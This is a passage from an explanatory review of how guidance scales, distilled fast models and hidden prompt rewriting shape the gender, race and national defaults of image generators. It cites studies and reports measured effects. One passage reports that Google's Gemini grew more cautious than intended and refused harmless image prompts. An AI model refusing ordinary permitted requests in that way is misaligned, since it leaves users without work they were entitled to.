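4. It multiplies this difference by the guidance scale *w*, adds the result to the null prediction, and uses the total to remove some noise.

As a formula, where ε is predicted noise:

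ε_guided = ε(null) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(null)]

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the null predictions cancel, leaving only the ordinary prediction for the prompt, so there is no guidance. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The usual setting is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the version of FLUX.2 discussed below.

In theory, guidance aims at this distribution of images:

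p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w

Here x is an image and y is the prompt. p(x) is how likely the model is to produce the image from the null prompt, and p(y | x) is how likely the prompt is as a caption for that image. Raising p(y | x) to a power above 1 favours images that fit the prompt unusually well. If "engineer" is a more likely caption for pictures of men than of women, this also favours pictures of men.

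### From guidance to group shares

A simplifying assumption turns this into a formula for groups. Suppose that p(y | x) has one value, c_M, for every image of a man and another, c_F, for every image of a woman. Adding up the target distribution over each group gives the odds of a man against a woman at scale w:

odds_w = odds_0 · (c_M / c_F)^w

The term odds_0 is the ratio of men to women that the model draws from the null prompt. Setting w = 1 shows that c_M / c_F equals odds_1 / odds_0, where odds_1 is the ratio for the prompt without guidance. Therefore:

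odds_w = odds_0 · (odds_1 / odds_0)^w

Suppose a model generates 1.2 men per woman overall, which is close to the ratio in LAION-400M, and 9 men per woman for "an engineer" without guidance. The second ratio is 7.5 times the first. With guidance at w = 2, the ratio for engineers becomes 1.2 × 7.5² = 67.5 men per woman, so women fall from 10% of engineers to about 1.5%. At w = 3 they fall to 0.2%. Guidance would exaggerate the imbalance in this way even if the model had learned its training data perfectly.

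The guidance formula compares a prompt with the model's overall mix rather than an even split, so guidance increases the share of men only if the prompt yields a larger share of men than the null prompt does. Guidance can therefore shrink a group that is already the majority for that prompt.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case with handwritten digits. They gave each digit a particular background colour in 90% of the training images, then applied strong guidance (12 on their scale, where 0 means no guidance, or 13 on the scale used here). Digits with vivid backgrounds such as red and green kept them, but the 9, which usually had a grey background in training, lost the grey completely. Grey was the average of all the colours, so guidance pushed nines away from it.

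### Where the formula breaks down

The assumption that p(y | x) is constant within each group is unrealistic, because some pictures of women look much more like pictures of engineers than others do. Without it, the formula becomes:

odds_w = odds_0 · [mean of p(y | x)^w over men] / [mean of p(y | x)^w over women]

Variation within a group can reverse the result. Suppose the starting odds are still 1.2 overall and 9 for engineers, and every man has a fit of 7.5 units. One woman in ten has a fit of 10 units, perhaps because she is wearing a hard hat, and the other nine have a fit of zero. The women's average fit is 1 unit, so women are still 10% of engineers without guidance. At w = 2, the mean squared fit is 56.25 for men and 10 for women, so the odds fall to 6.75 and women's share rises to about 13%.

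Real samplers also depart from the target distribution. The guided prediction corresponds to the target at each individual noise level, but following these predictions from step to step does not generally produce finished images in the target's proportions. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the target as an idealised, local interpretation of guidance in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

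The simple formula still has roughly the right shape. It implies that prompts should fall on a straight line when their log odds at one guidance scale are plotted against their log odds at another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, fitted such lines for three image generators and accounted for 88–96% of the variation, but this does not show that the lines have the slope the formula gives.

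They also ran a small experiment in which digits stood for occupations and red or green for gender. The share of red in the training images ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without guidance, the model stayed within about two percentage points of these shares. Guidance moved it away from them, and about two-thirds of that movement came between the two lowest scales tested. This may be because, under the formula, w = 2 already turns an 80–20 split into 94–6 when the overall mix is balanced, which leaves little room for further change.

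In a variant of the experiment, a separate classifier guided the image model. Reversing the classifier's colour bias reversed the direction of the amplification, even though the image model was the same. This is good evidence that guidance can cause amplification by itself.

### How far the default moves

Kim and colleagues split the total bias for a group into two parts:

total bias = [share at scale w − share at the reference scale] + [share at the reference scale − target share]

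They call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. The reference scale is 1 for an ordinary model and, for a debiased model, the scale at which the developer debiased it.

To measure both parts, they generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with three runs of 100 images for each combination. They used CLIP to label gender and discarded images for which its confidence was below 0.7. Discarding these images could affect the results if ambiguous faces are more common at low scales, where image quality is worse.

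On FLUX.2, the women's share for a typical occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points between scales of 1 and 5. A user who changes this setting to get sharper images may therefore also change the share of women in them.

The researchers' remedy, StayFair, moves the null prompt's embedding along the line between "male" and "female" until the women's share is about the same at low and high scales. In the formula, this brings odds_0 closer to odds_1, and if the two are equal, guidance has no effect on the odds. The table shows how far the women's share was from 50% at the worst scale for each occupation, averaged over occupations.

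| Model | Scales tested | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5–12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5–7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 1.0–5.0 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

StayFair roughly halved the variation on FLUX.2, from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with little change in image quality. But a share 36 points away from even is still an 86–14 split. Most of the imbalance was already there without guidance, and a method that holds the share steady cannot remove it. The gain was smaller for Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because of the guidance scales tested, since most of the shift may already have happened by a scale of 2.5.

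StayFair searches for the right adjustment to each prompt. A version that uses less compute estimates the adjustment from ten test images. On Stable Diffusion 3, across four wordings per occupation, this version reduced the variation from 9.9 to 8.6 points for new prompts, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

The share of women in a debiased model's images can also vary with the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each debiased with a different existing method at a scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the women's share varied by 13.2 points with the first method and 19.3 with the second. StayFair reduced this to 7.6 and 9.4. Debiasing a separate model for each scale did not solve the problem, because the models erred in different directions, and the first method's variation rose to 30.6 points. Debiasing a single model at randomly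 chosen scales cut the second method's variation to 12.0 points but left it further from an even split on average.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the effect of higher guidance on the racial makeup of images varied by occupation. It increased the majority group's share for authors, reduced it for singers and scientists, and increased the shares of two groups for photographers. StayFair cut the overall variation by only a fifth, from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

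### Why male majorities grow more

Girrbach and colleagues found that image generators exaggerate male majorities more reliably than female ones, and guidance may help explain why. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, using four wordings of each prompt. On FLUX.2, the higher scale increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of the male-majority cases and 39.6% of the female-majority ones. Where the share increased, it rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points for men and 13.1 for women.

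On Stable Diffusion 3, the corresponding percentages were 75.0% (39 of 52) and 70.8% (34 of 48), a difference small enough to be chance. When majorities did grow, male ones again grew more (8.4 points against 5.2). The results also depend on how occupations are classified. Photographers count as a female-majority occupation because 50.7% of them are women, so a model that draws mostly male photographers and exaggerates that skew is counted as failing to amplify a female majority.

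The simplified formula does not predict this pattern if the model's overall mix leans towards men, as LAION's does. With 1.2 men per woman overall, a 90% majority of women grows slightly more than a 90% majority of men. At w = 2, men would fall from 10% to 1.0% of nurses, and women would fall from 10% to 1.5% of engineers.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the null prompt leans towards women in the newer models, so guidance, which subtracts the null prediction, pushes images towards men. They infer this from the share of women at which guidance switches from reducing that share to increasing it, which was 61% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% on FLUX.2. With 63% in the formula, the asymmetry reverses, and women fall to 0.7% of engineers and men to 2.1% of nurses. The formula also predicts that an occupation with 55% women without guidance would have only 31% at FLUX.2's usual scale of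 4.

To test the explanation, the researchers shifted the null prompt towards men, which moved the turning point to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% on FLUX.2. The gap between the growth of male and female majorities nearly disappeared on Stable Diffusion 3, falling from 3.8 points to 0.3, but on FLUX.2 it only fell from 8.2 to 4.7. A null prompt that leans towards women therefore seems to be a cause, though not the only one on FLUX.2.

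Nobody outside the companies knows where the lean comes from, because the training data for both models are private. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced gender during training. If so, an attempt to include more women could have made guidance push harder towards men. This explanation does not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose turning point was on the male side. A surplus of men in the training images remains the more likely cause for models of that generation.

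A turning point can also make a model sensitive to wording. Two neutral prompts for the same occupation may start on opposite sides of it, and guidance then moves their results further apart. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that the spread in the share of men across five wordings increased from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With only 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points when the true share is 80%, so much of the reported spread could be sampling error.

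### Steps and added noise

The number of denoising steps also affects the default. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. A score for image quality levelled off early, but the share of men kept rising as steps were added.

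The researchers suggest that using few steps introduces numerical errors. Early errors push an image off its usual path, and later steps turn it into a plausible picture that may be of a rarer kind. The researchers argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model learned, so a setting with few steps looks fairer because it is less accurate. For someone using the model, though, the default is whatever their own settings produce, and audits are hard to compare if they leave out the guidance scale and number of steps.

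Experiments with smaller models show that the effect of the number of steps depends on whether the sampler adds fresh noise to the image between steps. Roos and colleagues trained a model on faces in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. With fresh noise, the model's output was less biased than the data after few steps and more biased after many. Without it, the number of steps made almost no difference in the small models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was an exception, since the number of steps affected its lawyer result even though the sampler added no fresh noise.

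Adding more fresh noise generally increased bias, although the researchers had expected it to produce more of the rare cases. They suggest that noise makes an image jump between possible paths, most of which lead to the majority group. This explanation holds only if jumps towards the majority are more likely than jumps away from it, which they assumed but did not test.

The timing of the noise also mattered. In the digit experiments, the noise level fell from 80 to 0 during generation. Noise that the sampler added while the level was above 40 or below 5 had no visible effect on the background colour, probably because the colour was still undecided above 40, and it was already fixed below 5. Similarly, Görgün and colleagues found that gender and age usually become fixed around the middle of the process, but a digit's background is a much simpler attribute than a person's gender.

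### Replacing a slow model with a fast one

Running an ordinary model for only four steps usually produces poor pictures. Developers therefore use a process called distillation to train new models that reproduce in one to four steps what the original does in about 30. This training rewards good images that match their prompts, but it doesn't necessarily preserve how often each kind of image appears.

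Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 pairs, each made up of a slow model and a fast replacement. Some pairs shared a slow model, so there were only five slow models in all. They wrote four prompts for each of 48 objects, such as "a photo of a car", and generated 64 images per prompt with each model. A vision-language model sorted the objects into 11 colours. Two samples from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers subtracted that difference from the total variation distance:

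adjusted shift = TV(slow, fast) − expected TV(slow, slow again)

For one fast model, LCM, this correction reduced the raw distance of 0.204 to an adjusted shift of 0.054, so most of the apparent change was sampling error. The table gives the adjusted shifts for eight of the 14 pairs.

| Slow model | Fast replacement | Steps | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | NitroFusion, four-step | 30 to 4 | 0.303 |
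| Stable Diffusion XL | Turbo | 30 to 4 | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | DMD2 | 30 to 4 | 0.235 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | NitroFusion, one-step | 30 to 1 | 0.228 |
| FLUX.1 dev | FLUX.1 schnell | 28 to 4 | 0.203 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | TDM | 28 to 4 | 0.170 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Lightning | 30 to 4 | 0.060 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | LCM | 30 to 4 | 0.054 |

A shift of 0.303 means that about 30% of the objects, beyond what chance would produce, would need a different colour to restore the original mix. The number of steps cannot explain the differences between NitroFusion, Turbo, DMD2, Lightning and LCM, because each replaces the same slow model with a four-step one. The training method seems to matter much more. Ranking six of the pairs by human labels for 1,000 images gives almost the same order.

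Turbo and DMD2 shifted away from grey objects and towards warm-coloured ones, while FLUX.1 schnell shifted the opposite way. Naming a colour in the prompt reduced the shift by 74–90% in the five pairs tested, so most of the shift occurred only when the prompt left the colour unspecified.

Users run DMD2 with guidance turned off, yet its colours shifted in nearly the same direction as the slow model's did when Yin and colleagues raised the guidance scale, as if the scale were about 15 instead of 5. Turbo did not fit this pattern and instead concentrated more of its images on the most common colour. These are correlations, so they do not establish how distillation produced either change.

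Colours are easier to label than people, but the researchers also ran a smaller demographic test, with 32 occupations and 64 images for each. They compared each fast model with its slow version.

| Fast model | Change in gender bias (95% interval) | Shift in perceived skin tone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo | +0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 (0.072 to 0.152) |
| LCM | +0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 (0.008 to 0.069) |
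| Lightning | +0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) |
| LCM for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) | not reported |

Faster models vary in how they affect gender bias. Turbo amplified the bias of Stable Diffusion XL. LCM and Lightning showed no clear change, though the uncertainty intervals include modest increases and decreases. LCM for Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly reduced the bias.

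LCM's small shift in skin tone is less certain than its interval suggests. In the researchers' simulations with no real shift, such intervals still excluded zero 56% of the time. Turbo's shift is nearly three times as large and harder to dismiss.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested the same three fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL and ranked them in a different order. Their score measures how closely the mix of genders, races and ages matches population or workforce statistics, with 100 as a perfect match. The original Stable Diffusion XL scored 89.3, followed by Turbo at 87.8, LCM at 86.9 and Lightning at 85.8.

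Both results can be right because the studies measure different things. Luo and colleagues combine three attributes and compare each model with outside statistics, so a change in age or race could lower the score while gender stayed the same. They include personal traits and social relationships as well as occupations. Both studies show that replacing a model can change its default, and that a result for one attribute does not carry over to another.

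The change can also spread if developers use a fast model's images as training data. Yin and colleagues trained object classifiers on generated pictures. Accuracy was lower with pictures from fast models than with pictures from slow ones, by 6.3 points on a test with equal numbers of each colour and by 10.3 points for the worst-recognised colour. Generating four times as many images and keeping a selection that matched the slow model's colours recovered most of the loss, but the process was then only about 1.5 times as fast as the slow model, instead of nearly seven times.

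### Auditing a range of settings

Because users can change the guidance scale, an audit at one setting may miss the worst result. Rahman and colleagues propose judging a model by its largest gap over a chosen set of scales:

Φ = max over w of |ρ(w) − ρ*|

Here ρ(w) is the average "masculine" score that CLIP gives the images at scale w, and ρ* is the reference, which they set at 0.5. They calculate a margin of error that covers all the scales at once. With N samples per scale, K scales and an error rate of α, it is:

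margin = √[log(2K/α) / (2N)]

For eight scales, 1,000 samples and α = 0.1, the margin is about 0.05. The audit detects a violation if the whole interval is above a tolerance, here 0.1. It supports the model if the whole interval is at or below the tolerance, and is otherwise inconclusive.

The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair:

| Prompt | Largest gap, ordinary guidance | Largest gap, StayFair |
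|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468, violation | 0.162–0.263, violation |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506, violation | 0.338–0.439, violation |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168, inconclusive | 0.041–0.142, inconclusive |

StayFair roughly halved the gap for lawyers, but no verdict changed.

Checking many scales takes a lot of computation, so Rahman and colleagues replaced most of the image generation with a small model that predicts how the CLIP score develops during denoising. This cut the time per sample from 5.04 seconds to 0.26. In 18 of 24 tests at unfamiliar scales, the predicted distribution of scores differed from the real one by no more than resampling would explain. In the other six, the error was larger, with a distance of up to 0.093 between the two distributions, nearly as large as the tolerance. The intervals in the table cover only sampling error, not this prediction error. The lawyer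 and librarian gaps under ordinary guidance are large enough to remain despite it, but the conclusion for lawyers with StayFair is less certain.

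## How hidden prompt rewriting changes the default

Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. If the user doesn't specify a person's gender or race, the language model can set it by adding it to the prompt.

### From a short prompt to a long one

Developers add this step because detailed prompts tend to produce better pictures. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* shows how it worked in DALL·E 3 in spring 2024, when "generate a banana" became a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. Urman and colleagues collected rewritten prompts about people, two of which appear here in shortened form:

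| System | User's prompt | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | a couple | A dark-haired man in a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress embrace on a beach at sunset |
| DALL·E 3 | a family | An East Asian mother and a white father picnic in a park with a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler |

Neither user prompt mentioned gender or race. Imagen's rewriter made the couple a man and a woman, while DALL·E's gave each member of the family a different ethnicity.

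If u is the user's prompt and r is a rewritten version, the two models together give this default:

P(g | u) = Σ P(r | u) · P(g | r)

In a hypothetical example, a rewriter specifies a man in 60% of its rewrites of "a cab driver", a woman in 10%, and no gender in 30%. The image model follows any stated gender and otherwise draws men 95% of the time. Men then make up 60% + 0.30 × 95%, or 88.5%, of the drivers. If the developer changed the image model to draw men and women equally often when no gender was stated, men would still make up 75%, because 70% of the rewritten prompts would already specify a gender, usually male.

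Most users cannot check how their prompts were rewritten. In the systems that Urman and colleagues studied, OpenAI and Google returned the rewritten text to programmers but did not show it on their websites. The company xAI also rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 its system began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten text.

### Generators built on language models

Image generators that use a language model to encode text, such as SANA, can add a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, to the user's words. Qwen-Image's instruction is to give details such as colour, shape, texture and spatial relationships, and it doesn't mention gender or race. The instruction changes the numbers that the image model receives, even if the language model doesn't write out a longer prompt.

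In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues tested whether such generators have more skewed defaults than older ones. They used four prompts for each of 256 occupations: the occupation alone, the occupation with one demographic attribute, the occupation with that attribute and an activity, and a long description written by the language model Qwen2.5. Eight image models each made ten images per prompt. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and the researchers left out any attribute stated in the prompt. Their bias score is 0 when a model draws every category equally often and 1 when all its images fall into one category.

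They conclude that generators built on language models are consistently more biased. Their main comparison used Llama 3.2 to label the images, and they repeated it on six of the models with two other labelling models:

| Generator | Built on a language model? | Bias, labelled by InternVL3 | Bias, labelled by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
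| FLUX.1 dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The pattern is less consistent than that conclusion suggests. With GPT-4o's labels, FLUX.1 Kontext scored above SANA. When the researchers changed the age categories, SANA also fell slightly below two of the older models. Qwen-Image, however, scored as the most biased every time. The generators also differ in size and training data, so comparing them cannot show that the language model is the cause.

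Removing the system prompt is a better test because everything else stays the same. For prompts that named only an occupation, this lowered the bias score from 0.859 to 0.845 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.847 for SANA. The system prompt's direct effect on the images seems small, given that the two types of generator differ by about 0.04 on average in the InternVL3 column. Removing it had a clearer effect on the text side, where the association between occupations and gender weakened.

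The long descriptions provide stronger evidence about the effect of rewriting itself. Qwen2.5 expanded "a cab driver" into a description of a man with a weathered face, and "a home health aide" into one of a woman in her late forties. The four older generators have no language model of their own to expand prompts. When Park and colleagues gave them the long descriptions instead of the bare occupations, the generators' bias scores rose by 0.02 to 0.09. Only the prompts changed, so the added text must have caused the increase.

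This test probably overstates what happens in a live product. The researchers used one description per occupation for all ten images, so a single "he" could make all ten people men. A rewriter that produces a new description for each request might write "he" for one user and "she" for the next.

### Rewriting the instructions

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, which replaces the developer's system prompt with a new one for each request. FairPro has the language model identify stereotypes or assumptions that might affect the image, based on the user's words, and then write a system prompt that avoids them. For "a female data engineer", the person should remain a woman while her age and ethnicity vary. The extra step makes image generation take about 5% longer on Qwen-Image and 23% longer on SANA.

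The researchers compared FairPro with simpler alternatives on the prompts that named only an occupation:

| Method | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more biased, so a general request for diversity may not work even when the language model receives it directly. The researchers ran each method only once, so the smaller differences could be chance, but FairPro's reductions are several times larger.

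Even so, FairPro leaves most of the skew in place. Across all four kinds of prompt, it lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA. Gender skew fell most, and age skew hardly changed. The CLIP score for how well images matched their prompts stayed the same for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA. Some of that drop may not reflect a worse match, because CLIP can give higher scores to stereotypical images.

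### Which countries get extra description

Urman and colleagues studied what rewriters add when a prompt names a country. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and used the English versions without a country as the baseline. They then translated each prompt and added a country, for 31 combinations of language and place. DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 rewrote all of them, except a few that the OpenAI systems refused.

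The Contextual Markedness Score measures how far the rewritten prompt for a country is from the rewritten baseline:

CMS = 1 − cos(e(baseline), e(country))

Here e turns each rewritten prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. A score of 0 means that naming the country made no difference.

A prompt without a country gets a description most like the one for the United States, which had the lowest average score in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom had the next lowest, from 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. These results fit the idea of an unmarked default.

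Some of each score is presumably random variation, since a language model rarely expands the same prompt the same way twice. The language of the prompts could also matter, because the baseline, American and British prompts were all in English. But it cannot explain the whole ranking, because Germany came third with prompts in German, ahead of Australia and India with prompts in English.

A high score is not necessarily a fault, because a living room in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio. The researchers therefore also checked whether rewriters used the same few words for a country regardless of the topic. For the Swiss and Finnish prompts, at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the rewritten prompts. The rewritten prompt for a lawyer in Finland included a street of snow-dusted buildings, and the one for an opposition politician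 in Australia included the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

DALL·E 3 also added ethnic groups. Its most distinctive words for China included "Han", "Uighur", "Hui" and "Zhuang", and those for Cameroon included "Fulani" and "Bantu". None of these words were in the top ten for either of the other systems. This looks like the result of an instruction to diversify people, applied country by country, although few viewers could tell from a generated face whether someone was meant to be Hui or Han.

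Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changed the pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two generators that do not rewrite prompts, FLUX.2 dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The rewritten prompts came from GPT Image and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Only with the rewritten prompts did kangaroos become distinctive of Australia and pubs become distinctive of the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

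This is good evidence that the rewriter caused many of the stereotyped details, at least for one rewriter and four countries. A smaller test with Switzerland gave similar results. The researchers did not count men and women or label race, so the study does not show how rewriting changes the gender or race of the people who appear, though they note that the same design could measure this.

### Using the rewriter to diversify people

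In 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that prompts that named no race or gender, such as "firefighter", would produce a wider range of people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes this as a technique "at the system level" but does not say whether it altered the prompt. The company reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It did not give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

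NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that some users, including BuzzFeed data scientist Max Woolf, thought the updated system followed their prompts less accurately. It also reports that other users suspected the diversity change was responsible. These were users' impressions, not results from a controlled comparison.

OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT, which rewrote users' prompts, to describe more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify group attributes. This raised the system's score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how well it followed its guidelines. A second rewriting step raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model used, but OpenAI launched without that step after weighing speed and user experience.

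OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with what users wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

Google had a much more public failure in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating images of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes complaints that Gemini generated images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people. Google paused the feature. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable".

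Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened. According to Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people. It also wanted Gemini to follow a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", and to respect historical settings. Two things went wrong:

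- The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people did not account for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate.
- The model gradually became more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

The first problem produced the Vikings and the second produced the refusals, so fixing one would not necessarily have fixed the other. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, though this is plausible because Gemini sent its requests to a separate image model, Imagen 2.

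### The cost in historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much asking for diversity reduces historical accuracy. They compiled 756 groups of people in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders took part. They then generated images of each group with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL·E 3, with and without a phrase asking for diversity, and used FairFace software to label the faces.

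The table shows the results for race in DALL·E 3. Phrase A asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and phrase B asked the model to consider that anyone could have the role, whatever their race or skin colour. Accuracy is the average share of seven racial categories that were correct in an image.

| Prompt | Accuracy for the largest group | Accuracy for all groups present | Extra racial groups per image |
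|---|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Phrase A | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Phrase B | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Phrase A with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Phrase B with facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both phrases lowered accuracy, which was already poor without them. A picture with the wrong largest group still gets five of the seven categories right, or 71%, so 77% is a low score. Hidden rewriting may also have affected the images made without either phrase, because Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's programming interface, which was rewriting DALL·E 3 prompts automatically when Urman's team tested it in January 2025. This might explain some of the extra groups in the first row.

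The paper's headline figure is an average increase of 182% in how far the diversity of the images departed from the historical record. This overstates the effect on race, where the increases were 50% and 63%. It is high because the gender figures for DALL·E 3 rose by about 300% from a low starting point. One set of those gender figures is also identical to the set for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error, so the results for race are safer to rely on.

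The remedy was to have a language model look up who took part and add that information to the prompt. With facts from Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 depicted race more accurately than it had with no request for diversity. Asking the language model to think step by step, without looking anything up, was less reliable. In some cases, its output stated that only men had taken part and then proposed changing that in the image.

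### What developers document now

OpenAI's next generator, released in ChatGPT in March 2025, was part of GPT-4o rather than a separate diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the model should fill in open details to suit the context and show "a relevant range of possibilities", rather than only the most common group. It should follow any attribute the user states, even if the result is historically inaccurate. OpenAI planned to improve the balance by training on more diverse examples, which would change the model itself rather than the prompt.

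| OpenAI's measurements | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in images of one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in images of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, in images of one person | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts for one person that gave more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Expected group shown when history or the prompt implied one | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o was more varied and more accurate on the historical test, so diversity does not have to reduce accuracy. But for 54% of the prompts that asked for one person, it still generated the same gender 20 times in a row.

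The DALL·E 3 column is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier account. In 2023 the company reported that the people DALL·E 3 drew were mostly female and that it had tuned the rewriter to diversify them. In the 2025 test, the same model drew mostly men, and 90% of the people it drew were white. The test prompts, which included "a doctor" and "a happy person", may explain the difference in gender, since the 2023 finding came from users' own requests. The figure for race suggests that the rewriter did little to diversify images of one person in this test, even if it diversified the family at the picnic.

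More recent documents contain less information. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason from a basic prompt to a finished image, which gives the system more opportunities to fill in unspecified details and a way to check historical ones. But the card reports no test of demographic bias. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, also reports no such test and does not mention rewriting prompts for diversity. OpenAI may still test for bias and rewrite prompts without reporting it. Independent audits such as Balestrio's are therefore the main evidence on recent systems.

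### Overriding the user or choosing for them

The complaint that rewriting overrides what users meant is strongest when the prompt already implies who should appear. Someone who asks for Vikings, for example, implies their race without stating it. A subtler problem is that even a well-chosen change can be objectionable if the user cannot see or refuse it. In the case of the DALL·E 3 family picture, a user who wanted a typical family, or one like their own, had no way to know that the system had assigned five ethnicities.

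The complaint is weaker for a prompt such as "a firefighter". Without rewriting, the training captions, text encoder and guidance scale determine the firefighter's gender and race, and they reflect what the user meant no better than a rewriter does. A rewriter with no instruction about diversity also fills in such details, as when Qwen2.5 made the cab driver a man, so a developer who removes the instruction but keeps the rewriter only changes how it fills them in.

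Both complaints can be right because they apply to different prompts. A system could keep the attributes determined by the wording or historical setting and vary only the rest. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that looking up facts helps with historical prompts, but a lookup can't show what a particular user had in mind. Which distribution to aim for when attributes are left open is a separate question.

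Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it would address much of the first complaint. OpenAI and Google have already returned this text to programmers, so displaying it should take little work. It would do less to address the second complaint, because most people would probably accept the suggested wording, so the developer's default would still determine most of the pictures.

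## What models add once a group is named

A prompt for "a woman engineer" specifies the engineer's gender, but the model must still choose an age, skin tone, clothes, pose and background. It draws these from a second-level default, the distribution of unspecified details once the prompt names a group. If models treat some groups as unmarked, naming one of them should change the picture less than naming a marked group does. Researchers also measure how much the images of one group vary, such as whether a model dresses all Egyptians alike.

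### Nationality in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan provided much of the early evidence in 2023, in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They used 136 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, starting with "a front-facing photo of a person" and adding a gender, a continent, one of 27 countries, or a gender and a place, and made 50 images per prompt. To compare two prompts, they used CLIP to calculate the similarity between every image from one and every image from the other, then averaged the 2,500 results.

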